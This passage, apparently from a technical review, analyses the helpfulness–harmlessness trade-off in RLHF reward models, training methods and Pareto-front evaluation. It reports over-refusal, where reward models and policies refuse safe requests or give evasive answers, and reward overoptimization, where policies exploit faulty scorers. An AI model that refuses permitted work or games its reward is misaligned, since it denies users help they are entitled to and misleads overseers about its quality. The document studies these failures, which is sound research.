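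The experiment can't show how often this happens, because reward models served as both annotators and judges. If the harmlessness model wrongly penalises offers of legitimate help, a policy that learns to avoid such offers gets a higher reward. Vu and colleagues also used GPT-4o to compare their trained policies with the initial ones, but they report the effect of excluding conflicts only in terms of reward.

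The results for and against filtering may differ because the studies used different training methods and different shares of inconsistent pairs. Vu and colleagues trained a single policy on its own fresh responses, using a method that adjusts each update when objectives conflict. Li and colleagues used existing pairs and combined the objectives by weighting, which may handle conflicts less well. Xu and colleagues found that adding 5–10% of mildly inconsistent pairs could improve helpfulness with little downside, whereas more than 20% could harm harmlessness. None of these teams separated real conflicts from scoring errors before deciding which pairs to keep. If people relabelled the conflicting pairs, engineers could remove only those caused by scoring errors and see whether the front improves without becoming narrower.

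### Letting annotators answer "incomparable"

Ordinary comparisons require a choice between two responses even when each is better in a different way. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) studies comparisons with four possible answers: the first option is better, the second is, they are equally good, or they are incomparable.

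They give two causes of incomparability. The annotator may lack information, face an ambiguous request or be somewhat irrational, or may see a real conflict between the options. Their model assumes a real conflict. For two objectives, let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the first option's lead on each. Every answer gets a score, and its probability is proportional to $e$ raised to that score:

| Answer | Score |
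|---|---|
| First is better | $(\delta_1+\delta_2)/2$ |
| Second is better | $-(\delta_1+\delta_2)/2$ |
| Equally good | $\alpha$ |
| Incomparable | $\gamma\,\lvert\delta_1-\delta_2\rvert/\sqrt2 + \beta$ |

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how readily the annotator gives the last two answers in general, and $\gamma$ describes how sensitive the annotator is to conflict. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.7$, the annotator prefers the first option 95% of the time if it leads by four points on both objectives. If it leads by four on one and trails by four on the other, the annotator answers "incomparable" 93% of the time. In forced-choice data, that second case would appear as an even split, as would a pair of identical responses.

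Even unlimited data of this kind leave part of the front unknown. Under some assumptions about how utility depends on observable features, the answers determine the sum of the two utilities, but they determine the difference only up to scale and don't show which objective is which. Suppose an option leads by 5 on helpfulness and trails by 3 on harmlessness. A lead of 3 and a deficit of 1 would give the same sum and half the difference, and so would predict the same answers if $\gamma$ were twice as large. The data can therefore show where the objectives conflict, but not how severely.

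This also affects the front. Drago and colleagues prove that the best policy at equal weights can always be recovered. With two objectives, the other policies found this way are also on the true front if the learned difference isn't too large, but they may cover only part of that front. For example, if the learned difference is half its true size, putting all the weight on one objective is equivalent to giving that objective a true weight of 0.75. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of utilities fit the same answers, and weightings far from equal can lead to policies that aren't on the true front.

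The results are mathematical, illustrated with a small simulated grid, so we don't know how people would use the fourth answer, "incomparable". If some prompts confused annotators and they gave that answer, the model could treat their confusion as a conflict of values, because the constant $\beta$ accounts only for a general tendency to answer "incomparable". Asking annotators for a reason would help, as would collecting some labels for each objective separately. Those labels would also show which objective is which.

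### A precedent from fairness research

Research on fair classifiers has already dealt with a trade-off that depends on faulty labels. Many studies had found that making a classifier treat groups more equally lowers its accuracy. Wick, Panda and Tristan pointed out in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) that the labels used to measure accuracy often contain the bias that fairness is meant to remove.

Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 50 qualified people in each, but its records wrongly list 25 of the qualified people in the second group as unqualified. A classifier that selects exactly the qualified applicants treats the groups equally and makes no mistakes, but it agrees with only 87.5% of the records. Copying the records would produce perfect agreement, even though the resulting decisions would be right for only 87.5% of the applicants. Anyone who measures accuracy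 against the records will therefore conclude that a fairer classifier is less accurate.

Wick and colleagues tested this by simulation, because real datasets rarely include unbiased labels. They based the data on COMPAS, a set of criminal records, and added label bias. Fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured against the biased labels, but the same classifiers were more accurate when measured against the unbiased ones.

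The reversal depends on the simulation's assumption that true labels are unrelated to group membership. Wick and colleagues say their conclusions don't apply where this is false. They also note that even where it is true, a fair classifier isn't necessarily accurate, since random guessing is also fair. According to the decision NeurIPS published on *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), reviewers were enthusiastic about the ideas but dissatisfied with the experiments. *How to be fair?* (2024) questioned the part of the study on unrepresentative samples.

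*ABCFair* (2024) provides stronger support. It compares fairness methods, and its datasets include one on school performance with both biased and unbiased labels. The trade-off again appeared on the biased labels and reversed on the unbiased ones. Methods that looked better by the usual measure did worse on the unbiased labels, so people relying on the faulty measure would misjudge both the trade-off and which method to choose. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) argues that if accuracy is relative to past unfairness, a trade-off between fairness and accuracy is only a trade-off between fairness and unfairness.

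A steerable model is a harder case because learned scores supply both axes of the chart, and either can be wrong. The fairness researchers also inferred what unbiased labels should look like by assuming that groups are equal, and that assumption has no obvious counterpart here. Their method can still be used to test whether the slope changes when the labels are replaced and the models are kept fixed.

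### Tests that tell the causes apart

Engineers can first compare settings at the same KL divergence, then repeat the comparison at a larger one to see how much of the trade-off's slope came from the KL budget. They can't determine this from proxy scores alone, because a larger budget also leaves more room for overoptimization.

Response length needs a separate check. If two reward models disagree about responses to the same prompt but agree when the responses are equally long, the disagreement is probably due to length, whether or not length should affect the scores.

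Another test is to score the same responses with a different pair of reward models. Because the responses haven't changed, any change in the slope must come from the scoring. An unchanged slope is less conclusive, since reward models trained on similar comparisons may have the same faults. When Xu and colleagues replaced their implicit reward models with ArmoRM, filtering still improved both helpfulness and harmlessness. That suggests their method doesn't depend on a particular scorer, but it doesn't show that either scorer identified the real conflicts.

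Engineers can test for limits of training and ability by searching for a response that is good on both objectives. If the model produces one among many samples, training failed to make such responses common. If only a stronger model or a human expert can write one, the limit is the model's ability. In one of Vu and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to manipulate people psychologically. A refusal that offers advice on active listening scores 7.0 for helpfulness and 17.9 for harmlessness, while a bare refusal scores −6.1 and 19.0. Adding the advice gains about 13 points in helpfulness and loses about one in harmlessness, so most of the apparent trade-off between helping and refusing disappears.

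An unsuccessful search proves less than a successful one, because it can miss rare good responses. If a model gives a good response once in a thousand attempts, 1,000 samples have a 63% chance of including one, and 3,000 have a 95% chance. People should also judge the selected responses, because picking the highest-scoring ones from thousands of samples favours those that the reward models overrate.

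Fresh human labels are the most direct check on the scores. A different group of people should judge each objective, to limit the halo effect, and they should be able to answer "equally good". If they see no difference between two refusals that the reward models rank in opposite orders, the conflict came from measurement. If people confirm 40 of 100 conflicting pairs, the margin of error on that 40% is about ten percentage points either way. The sample should also include pairs that the reward models rank in the same order, since a halo or a shared bias can hide real conflicts in them.

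Several people should judge each pair of answers, and some of them should judge both helpfulness and harmlessness, on separate occasions. Averaging the judgments would hide cases like the cancer patient's question, where each person finds one answer both more helpful and less harmful, but people disagree about which answer that is. The deployer then has to decide whose judgment to follow, and changing the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness doesn't settle that.

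## How much of the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness is real

Researchers have studied helpfulness and harmlessness more closely than any other pair of objectives, and the Pareto front between them has shifted several times since 2022. Each shift followed a change to the labels, the reward or the training method, so the shifts provide some evidence about what caused the trade-off.

### When evasive answers counted as harmless

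Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic collected preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness separately in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for ordinary assistance and picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. For harmlessness, the workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which then counted as the rejected one. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When the researchers labelled a sample of pairs themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time.

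Bai and colleagues then trained reward models on mixtures of 42,000 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, varying the share of each from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. A reward model trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other kind. They read this as evidence that the objectives are anti-correlated. However, the two datasets contain different requests, so the two failures need different explanations. If someone asks how to make a bomb, a helpfulness model gives the answer that complies a higher score, which reflects a real conflict of values. If someone asks for help with a cover letter, hardly any answer does harm. A harmlessness model that usually gives the less helpful letter a higher score has learned something false, perhaps that declining is always safer, so this conflict comes from faulty measurement.

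Larger reward models were better at learning from helpfulness and harmlessness data together. Increasing the weight on the harmlessness data tenfold reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. A conflict between the two values wouldn't shrink with a larger reward model, so limited ability is probably a source of much of the trade-off in small models.

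Many early policies also recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had overoptimized harmlessness and undertrained helpfulness. A policy can probably score very well on a hostile prompt just by replying "I can't answer that", which is easier to learn than giving a useful answer. By the end of training, the policy's harmlessness scores were in the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed this, so some of the lost helpfulness came from the training mixture.

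The labelling procedure also contributed to the trade-off. Because workers chose the more harmful response and continued the conversation from there, the data showed what to avoid but contained few good replies to dangerous requests. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that behaved like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it. Training on their comparisons did little to favour such replies over bare refusals.

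### Changing what harmlessness rewards

Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Constitutional AI* that their crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness. The researchers replaced the human harmlessness labels with a model's judgments based on 16 short principles. First, a model trained only for helpfulness answered hostile prompts, criticised its answers according to one of the principles and rewrote them. The researchers fine-tuned a new model on the rewritten answers. A language model then chose the less harmful response from each pair the new model produced, again according to one of the principles. The researchers combined 182,831 of these choices with 135,296 human judgments of helpfulness, fitted a reward model to them and used its scores to train the new model further.

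In crowdworkers' comparisons, the resulting policies were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than those trained on the older human labels, and they were almost never evasive. The older front was therefore not the limit of what these models could do.

The evaluators' instructions had also changed, which makes it harder to say how far the front moved. Evaluators now had to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, while the older policy had learned from workers who judged harm alone. The older policy lost points for evasiveness that its training had rewarded, and its harmlessness rating fell late in training. The researchers also used a model to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 4, how successfully a conversation had drawn out something harmful. By that measure, the older policy became less harmful as training went on. The policy therefore appears to have improved or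 worsened depending on whether evasive answers count against harmlessness.

The new labels also had faults. Policies trained for too long became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory replies seemed to help, as did limiting the labels' confidence. When the judging model reasoned step by step, its probabilities came close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers kept them between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 60% corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.41 points between two responses, so extreme answers receive less reward.

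Some conflict remained after the labels changed. When the helpful-only model revised its answers to hostile prompts several times, harmlessness scores rose with each revision and helpfulness scores fell. The first drafts often gave people the dangerous help they had asked for, and removing that help really does make the answers less useful to them.

### Separate labels for each quality

If annotators give only one overall judgment, they each have to decide for themselves how to weigh safety against helpfulness. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) compared this with asking for separate judgments of helpfulness and safety. Annotators agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% on a single overall preference.

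These differences are larger than they look, because two people guessing at random would agree half the time. If each pair has one correct answer and annotators make independent mistakes at the same rate, the agreement rates imply that an annotator is right 81% of the time on helpfulness, 79% on safety and 74% on the overall preference. Part of the disagreement on overall preference probably came from people weighing the two qualities differently. The remaining disagreement could come from carelessness or a real difference in standards, and agreement rates can't separate the two. They also don't show whether a response that is better on one quality tends to be worse on the other.

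Dai and colleagues fitted a reward model to the helpfulness labels and a cost model to the safety labels, then trained a policy to maximise the reward while keeping the cost below a limit. A multiplier adjusts the weight given to cost during training. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) reports that policies trained this way significantly outperformed policies trained on a single preference. The two sets of policies differed in both labels and training method, so the result doesn't show how much separate labelling contributed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that *Safe RLHF* doesn't guarantee that the policy will meet its cost limit.

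Asking raters about helpfulness and harmlessness separately doesn't guarantee independent ratings either. The rating guide in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the approach to models that also take images, gives a bare refusal a harmlessness rating of zero because it doesn't help the conversation. The top ratings require a detailed explanation. This builds the halo effect into the instructions, since a one-line refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent is unhelpful but perfectly harmless. Training on these ratings may also make the harmlessness model favour longer responses.

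### Rewarding safe help instead of refusal

OpenAI changed the reward instead. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with two versions of a question about igniting a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from a distance. Both ask for the same current, battery type and circuit resistance. OpenAI's o3 model, which was trained to comply or refuse based on a request's apparent intent, fully answered one version and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious.

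In the new method, one model scores a response's safety $s$ and another its helpfulness $h$, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A response can earn a high $h$ directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives. The next table compares the product with weighted sums for three responses to a dangerous request, using invented scores:

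| Response | $h$ | $s$ | Sum, equal weights | Sum, 0.8 on helpfulness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

With a high enough weight on helpfulness, the sum gives a higher reward to the full instructions than to the safe alternative. The product never does, because a safety score of zero makes the whole reward zero. However, the product has no weights for a deployer to adjust, and it still depends on accurate scores. If the safety model mistakenly gave the full instructions 0.7, their reward would rise from 0 to 0.7 and beat the safe alternative. The same mistake about a response with $h = 0.1$ would add only 0.07, so the product is most sensitive to safety errors on the most helpful responses.

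To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that were meant to differ only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, automatic graders rated the version trained with the new method safer on ambiguous requests, which could serve good or bad purposes, and about equally safe on harmless and malicious ones. Among safe responses, its helpfulness was slightly higher on harmless and ambiguous requests and more than one point higher, on a scale from 1 to 4, on malicious ones.

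This last gain partly follows from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with good alternatives up to 3. Training had rewarded such alternatives too. The human evaluation is better evidence, because reviewers used their own judgment and didn't see OpenAI's content policy. They compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| Model | Rated safe | Judged more helpful than the other in its pair |
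|---|---|---|
| Controlled test: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled test: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

In the controlled test, the new version was much more helpful than the refusal-trained one and at least as safe, so refusal training had left the model less helpful than it could have been without any loss of safety. The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking is less informative because those models also differ in architecture, data and general ability.

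Part of the old trade-off also came from the rules for judging safety. OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behaviour required models to refuse anything that too closely resembled a request for advice on wrongdoing. The revised policy bases refusal on whether the answer would make harm materially easier, so a model may now describe common car-theft methods in general terms. A safety score based on the earlier policy would have penalised that answer even if it gave a thief no real help.

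Unsafe responses also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. A chart that counts every unsafe response equally would not show this improvement.

### Interference inside a reward model

The tension seen in 2022 between helpfulness and harmlessness preference data is still visible in newer reward models. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models on the HH-RLHF dataset from Bai, Jones and colleagues. They trained six base models from the SmolLM2 and GPT-2 families on the helpfulness data, the harmlessness data and both together, using three random seeds for each combination.

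They then checked whether the reward models scored answers above refusals for safe requests and refusals above answers for unsafe ones. XSTest, one of the tests, includes safe requests that a model might mistake for dangerous ones.

| Test | Right choice | Trained for harmlessness | Trained for helpfulness | Trained for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, safe requests | Answer | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |
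| XSTest, unsafe requests | Refuse | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| Another safety test, safe requests | Answer | 11.6% | 91.7% | 57.8% |
| Another safety test, unsafe requests | Refuse | 97.4% | 8.3% | 84.0% |
| Dangerous requests | Refuse | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |

The harmlessness models preferred the refusal for about 94% of the safe XSTest requests. This is strong evidence of over-refusal, and a value conflict can't explain it, because answering these requests harms no one. A steerable model that used such a reward model would learn to refuse safe requests as the deployer raised the weight on harmlessness.

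Tanwar and Atanasova emphasise that models trained for both objectives often do worse than specialists trained for one, which they attribute to interference. But the specialists are a misleading baseline on XSTest. A reward model that always preferred refusals would average 50%, because it would get every unsafe request right and every safe one wrong. The harmlessness specialists average 52% and the helpfulness specialists 51%, so they hardly distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones. The models trained for both objectives average 75%.

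Their measure of "behavioural retention" has the same weakness. It takes the comparisons that at least one specialist got right and measures the share that the mixed model also got right. If the two specialists always choose opposite responses, one of them is right every time, even if neither can tell safe requests from unsafe ones, so the mixed model's retention equals its accuracy. On the safe XSTest requests, the two figures are close, at 68% and 64%.

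The harmlessness models' advantage on adversarial tests of helpfulness may have a similar origin. On one of these tests they scored 74%, against 23% for the helpfulness models and 21% for the mixed ones. Reversing all the helpfulness models' choices would give a score of 77%. The harmlessness models may therefore just give lower scores to responses that look helpful, which produces the right choice when the test is designed to make the worse response look better. On ordinary instructions they scored only 16%, compared with 96% for the helpfulness models.

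Tanwar and Atanasova zeroed the output of the 10% of reward-model neurons with the highest average activity on each objective's data. In the harmlessness models, this lowered accuracy on the harmlessness tests by 12 points on average. In the helpfulness models, it lowered accuracy on the helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised accuracy on the harmlessness tests by about 5. They infer that neurons serving one objective often suppress the other.

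A simpler reading of the XSTest results is that removing the selected neurons weakened the harmlessness models' general tendency to refuse but did not change how well they distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones. Their accuracy fell from 98.7% to 71.2% on unsafe requests and rose from 5.8% to 32.8% on safe ones, leaving the average at 52%. In the mixed models, the average fell from 75% to 57%, so some of the neurons removed there had evidently helped to tell the two kinds of request apart.

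The best evidence of interference comes from neurons that both specialists use heavily. The sets of neurons selected for the two specialists overlap by about 50%, compared with 30% for random selections. Removing the shared neurons from the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Removing neurons selected for only one objective lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

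The researchers also copied the activity of the shared neurons from each specialist into the mixed model. They scored a test +1 if the two transplants changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. The average on harmlessness tests was −0.5, compared with +0.375 for random neurons. On helpfulness tests it was close to zero for both sets of neurons. The specialists therefore use some of the same neurons in incompatible ways, at least when judging whether to refuse.

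Such interference limits what a reward model can learn from both objectives at once. It doesn't show that the objectives conflict, since the models also fail on safe requests. These reward models were small, and Bai, Jones and colleagues had found that the tension shrinks as models get larger. Separate reward models would keep the objectives from competing for neurons, but a deployer would have to combine one that almost always favours refusing with another that almost always favours complying.

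### Updates that improve both objectives

A change of training algorithm can also move the front. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues present RACO, which trains directly on preference labels without separate reward models. At each step, it computes the gradient of the DPO loss for each objective, which gives the direction that improves that objective fastest. It combines these directions using the deployer's weights into $g_0$ and adds a correction:

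$$g = g_0 + c\,\lVert g_0\rVert\,\frac{G}{\lVert G\rVert}$$

The direction $G$ is another mixture of the gradients, chosen to protect the objective that would otherwise do worst. The size of the correction is limited by $c$. In the two-parameter example from the previous section, the usual step at equal weights raised helpfulness by 3 and lowered harmlessness by 0.5. With $c = 0.4$, the correction points entirely towards harmlessness, and the new step raises helpfulness by 2.05 and harmlessness by 0.13.

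Without a limit, the correction can favour the objective the deployer cares about less. RACO therefore caps each objective's share in $G$ at its stated weight. In the researchers' tests, the cap mattered most at weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

Chen and colleagues trained four models of about 4 billion parameters on the helpfulness and harmlessness labels of BeaverTails and compared RACO with two other methods that need no reward model. RACO generally gave better trade-offs between the two goals, according to scores from two judge models. But when harmlessness was weighted heavily, RACO scored slightly lower on harmlessness than the other methods and much higher on helpfulness.

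A separate comparison used GPT-5.1 as the judge, with instructions to put harmlessness first. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won all eight match-ups, with win rates from 53% to 77%. At equal weights, it won five of the eight.

Chen and colleagues prove that RACO settles only at points where the ordinary weighted loss is also flat, so it seeks the same kind of solution as training on that loss. For a language model, that loss has many such points, and two methods may reach different ones or stop at different distances from them. The improvement is therefore evidence that a limit of the training method caused some of the earlier trade-off. However, models produced all of the scores, so part of the improvement could reflect the judges' preferences. The front also still slopes after the correction, so some trade-off remains.

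### Agents that stay on one line

The most striking evidence for a persistent trade-off comes from agents, language models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) uses ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without saying how much.

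Plaut used DPO to train four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters for safety alone, for helpfulness alone, for one after the other in either order, or for both together. Other language models scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Across all the trained models, larger gains in safety went with larger losses of helpfulness, and the relationship was roughly linear ($R^2 = 0.77$). Models trained for both objectives together followed the same trend.

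Yet the training data included agents that were both safe and helpful, such as GPT-5.1. Among all the recorded attempts in the data, safety and helpfulness had almost no correlation ($R^2 = 0.01$). Plaut lists the typical scores for several kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses completely | 3 | 0 |
| Completes the task directly but unsafely | 0–1 | 3 |
| Notices missing details and offers clear options | 3 | 2 |
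| Gathers information, then acts safely | 3 | 3 |

The last row shows that the objectives are compatible on many of these tasks. Safety and helpfulness scores could still fall on a straight line if training mainly changed how often an agent acts immediately instead of asking first. Suppose acting immediately scores 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, while asking first scores 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. As the agent asks more often, its average helpfulness then falls by one point for every two points it gains in safety.

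The scoring also makes the trade-off look worse than it is. One agent raised the metformin dose to a guessed 1,500 mg and scored 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, the same model asked for the intended dose and scored 2. Plaut had deliberately removed safety from the instructions for judging helpfulness, so the score measured how fully the agent completed the task, even though a nurse would be unlikely to find a guessed dose more helpful than a question.

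The rule for choosing training pairs may explain why training for both helpfulness and harmlessness didn't produce the best behaviour. Plaut kept a pair only if the two attempts' average scores differed by at least two points. An attempt with full marks averages 3, so it could only be paired with one averaging 1 or less. A complete refusal typically averages 1.5, and an unsafe but successful attempt at least 1.5. At these scores, neither could be paired with a full-marks attempt, so the combined training never taught a model to prefer the best behaviour to either extreme, only to avoid attempts that were poor on both counts.

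Plaut notes that the combined dataset was also much smaller than the others, and leaves open whether the cause is DPO, the amount of data or some deeper interaction between safety and helpfulness. The order of training also mattered. Training for helpfulness after safety preserved 84% of the safety gain, measured against training for helpfulness alone. The reverse order preserved only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain. Since both orders used the same data, the way training changes a model explains this difference more easily than a conflict between the objectives does. The study covers one benchmark and one training method, and none of the four trained models was close to the state of the art.

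### Requests on which the conflict remains

Better labels and training can't remove every conflict. On the pyrogen question, GPT-5 refused to give currents or resistances, but it suggested fireworks safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers and a circuit model without numbers. A licensed technician might find this useful, but it isn't the answer he asked for. Someone planning an attack could send the same words, and any response with the numbers would help both of them. A more accurate score for the response could not resolve this conflict, though knowing more about the person could in a particular case.

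Other requests leave even less room to be both helpful and harmless. If a user says "I want to blow up this building", OpenAI's policy calls for a polite refusal, even when the information requested is general enough to give to anyone else. Yuan and colleagues' reward can still credit such a refusal with indirect help if it supports the person's wellbeing, but a judge who counts only what the user asked for would give it almost no credit. The best response to this request can therefore score well on both objectives only under Yuan and colleagues' definition of helpfulness. The trade-off that remains after better training depends partly on whether helpfulness means serving a person's request or their interests.

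## How flawed curves mislead the people who choose a setting

A deployer who has decided what helpfulness should mean still has to choose a weight. Deployers usually consult a front, either published with the method or produced by their own engineers. Its reliability depends on what scored the responses.

### How published fronts are scored

Six works from 2025 and 2026 show the range of practice. In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, He and Maghsudi (2025) train models on pairs of rewards such as humour and length. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) build a reward from 89 written criteria and then change the weights on some of them. The table lists these two with four works whose results appeared in earlier sections.

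| Work | Source of the training signal | Source of the reported scores | Outside judge | Weightings compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and Aletras, helpfulness and harmlessness | Learned reward and cost models | The same models | None | 11 |
| He and Maghsudi | Rewards for sentiment, humour, harmlessness and length | The same rewards | None in the main results | None, as the method sets the weights |
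| Vu and colleagues | Labels simulated by reward models | The same reward models | GPT-4o | 1 |
| Ichihara and colleagues, translation | Accuracy and readability rewards | The same rewards | GPT-4o-mini | 1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Existing preference labels | Two judge models | GPT-5.1 | Several |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Scores from the model that they then train | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-luna | Several |

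In four of the six, the reported scores come from the same rewards used in training. This is reasonable for comparing how far two algorithms raise given rewards, but a deployer needs to know how the responses themselves change. He and Maghsudi trained Llama-2 7B to give responses that were harmless and as long as possible. Both reward curves rose, but a model that learned to pad harmless answers would produce the same curves.

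Vu et al. and Ichihara et al. added an outside judge, but each compared only one weighting, so the judge checked a single policy rather than the shape of a front. The check was still useful, because in the translation experiment the judge usually preferred the original model's Japanese translations to those of ordinary GRPO, even though GRPO's had a higher readability score.

Both Chen and colleagues and Gaebler and colleagues compared several weightings using scorers that had not supplied the training signal, but no result in the table comes from human judges. Gaebler and colleagues also kept only the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts where the response judged more helpful was also judged less safe. A trade-off is expected on such prompts, and the slope would probably be flatter on a deployer's ordinary traffic.

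### Why hypervolume can rise when policies get worse

Researchers often reduce a front to its hypervolume, which grows whenever the scores grow, even if errors in the reward models caused the increase. In the Gaussian example with opposed length errors, consider the front formed by every weighting at a KL divergence of 1, with area measured from the reference policy's scores, (0, 0). This front covers an area of 1.81 by the proxy scores but 1.27 by the true rewards. Reward models without errors would have produced a front with an area of 1.57 on either measure. Anyone who compared only the areas by proxy score would prefer the policies trained on the faulty reward models.

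Two competing methods usually share reward models, which removes some of this problem. The problem returns if one method exploits a fault in those models more than the other does, because the method that optimizes harder then gets the larger area.

A single inflated score can also raise the hypervolume. In the four-policy example from the first section, the hypervolume was 48. If an error raised the helpfulness score of policy D from 8 to 12, the hypervolume would rise to 60, although no policy had changed. *Pareto Optimization to Accelerate Multi-Objective Virtual Screening* (2023), a paper on computer searches for useful molecules, calls the measure "slightly misleading" because the outliers that raise it may turn out to be worthless in the laboratory.

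Branke (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise*, shows the effect with another common measure, R2. For each of many possible preferences, R2 takes the lowest cost among the available options, and then it averages these costs. Branke added random errors to a set of options whose true costs he knew. He compared R2 on the perceived costs with a revised version, in which each person picks the option that looks cheapest and then pays its true cost. Lower is better in both columns:

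| Largest error added | R2 on perceived costs | True cost of the options picked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.75 | 12.96 |
| 0.05 | 11.66 | 13.10 |
| 0.1 | 10.18 | 13.19 |
| 0.2 | 7.06 | 13.41 |

As the errors grew, the standard measure improved by almost half, but the choices got slightly worse. The revised measure works only where a researcher knows the true costs. Branke leaves a similar revision of hypervolume to future work.

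### The optimizer's curse

The option with the highest measured score tends to be one whose measurement error raised its score. Decision analysts call the resulting disappointment the optimizer's curse. Suppose eleven settings are equally good and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the eleven scores will exceed the true value by 0.16 on average. With three objectives and weights in steps of 0.1, there are 66 settings and the average excess is 0.24.

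Errors of this size can matter on real fronts. Karouzos and Aletras generated one response per prompt at each setting and averaged the scores over 1,354 prompts. If we assume that individual helpfulness scores had a standard deviation of 5, each average would have a standard error of 0.14. On Qwen3.5-9B the eleven averages spanned 1.93 points, or about 0.19 per step. Neighbouring settings would then be hard to tell apart, although using the same prompts at every setting cancels part of the noise, because a hard prompt lowers the score at all of them.

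Few papers report enough to judge this, but Vu and colleagues give the spread over three evaluation seeds. On PKU-SafeRLHF with Qwen3.5-9B, their method's average reward was 10.72 against 9.37 for random selection, with a spread of 0.06. On HelpSteer, the same comparison gave 69.55 against 69.46, with spreads of about 0.15, so the difference could easily be chance. These spreads also leave out the variation between training runs, because all three evaluations used the same trained model.

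Engineers can remove most of this bias by choosing a setting on one half of the prompts and reporting its scores on the other half. A deployer who picks a weight between two tested ones should test that weight too. *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2021) makes the similar point that when a statistical model predicts a design will be good, someone has to measure the design to check the prediction.

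Testing on new prompts doesn't remove the reward model's own errors, because it will make the same errors on the new responses. Choosing the setting with the top score then favours settings whose scores those errors inflate most, and the inflation doesn't shrink as the test set grows.

### Four errors of choice

Suppose a deployer in the Gaussian example values a setting at three times its gain in helpfulness plus its gain in harmlessness. Both scores have the same scale here, so the matching weight on helpfulness is 0.75. With real reward models, even this step can go wrong, because the stated weight may not be the one that takes effect.

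| Policy at a KL divergence of 1 | Proxy gains (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Proxy value | True gains | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reward models, weight 0.75 | 1.89, −0.38 | 5.29 | 1.13, 0.38 | 3.78 |
| Faulty reward models, weight 0.583 | 1.44, 0.48 | 4.80 | 1.12, 0.80 | 4.16 |
| Sound reward models, weight 0.75 | 1.34, 0.45 | 4.47 | 1.34, 0.45 | 4.47 |

On the proxy front, the setting 0.75 has the highest proxy value, 5.29. No policy at this distance from the reference policy could really achieve a value that high.

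A flawed curve can lead people to choose a dominated setting. The policy at a weight of 0.75 is worse on both true objectives than the policy at 2/3, but neither looks dominated on the proxy front.

Deployers can also give up too much harmlessness for a gain in helpfulness that is mostly illusory. Between the weights of 0.583 and 0.75, the helpfulness score rises by 0.45, but true helpfulness rises by only 0.01 and true harmlessness falls by 0.42. The deployer loses more than thirty points of harmlessness per point of helpfulness, but considers a point of helpfulness worth only three points of harmlessness.

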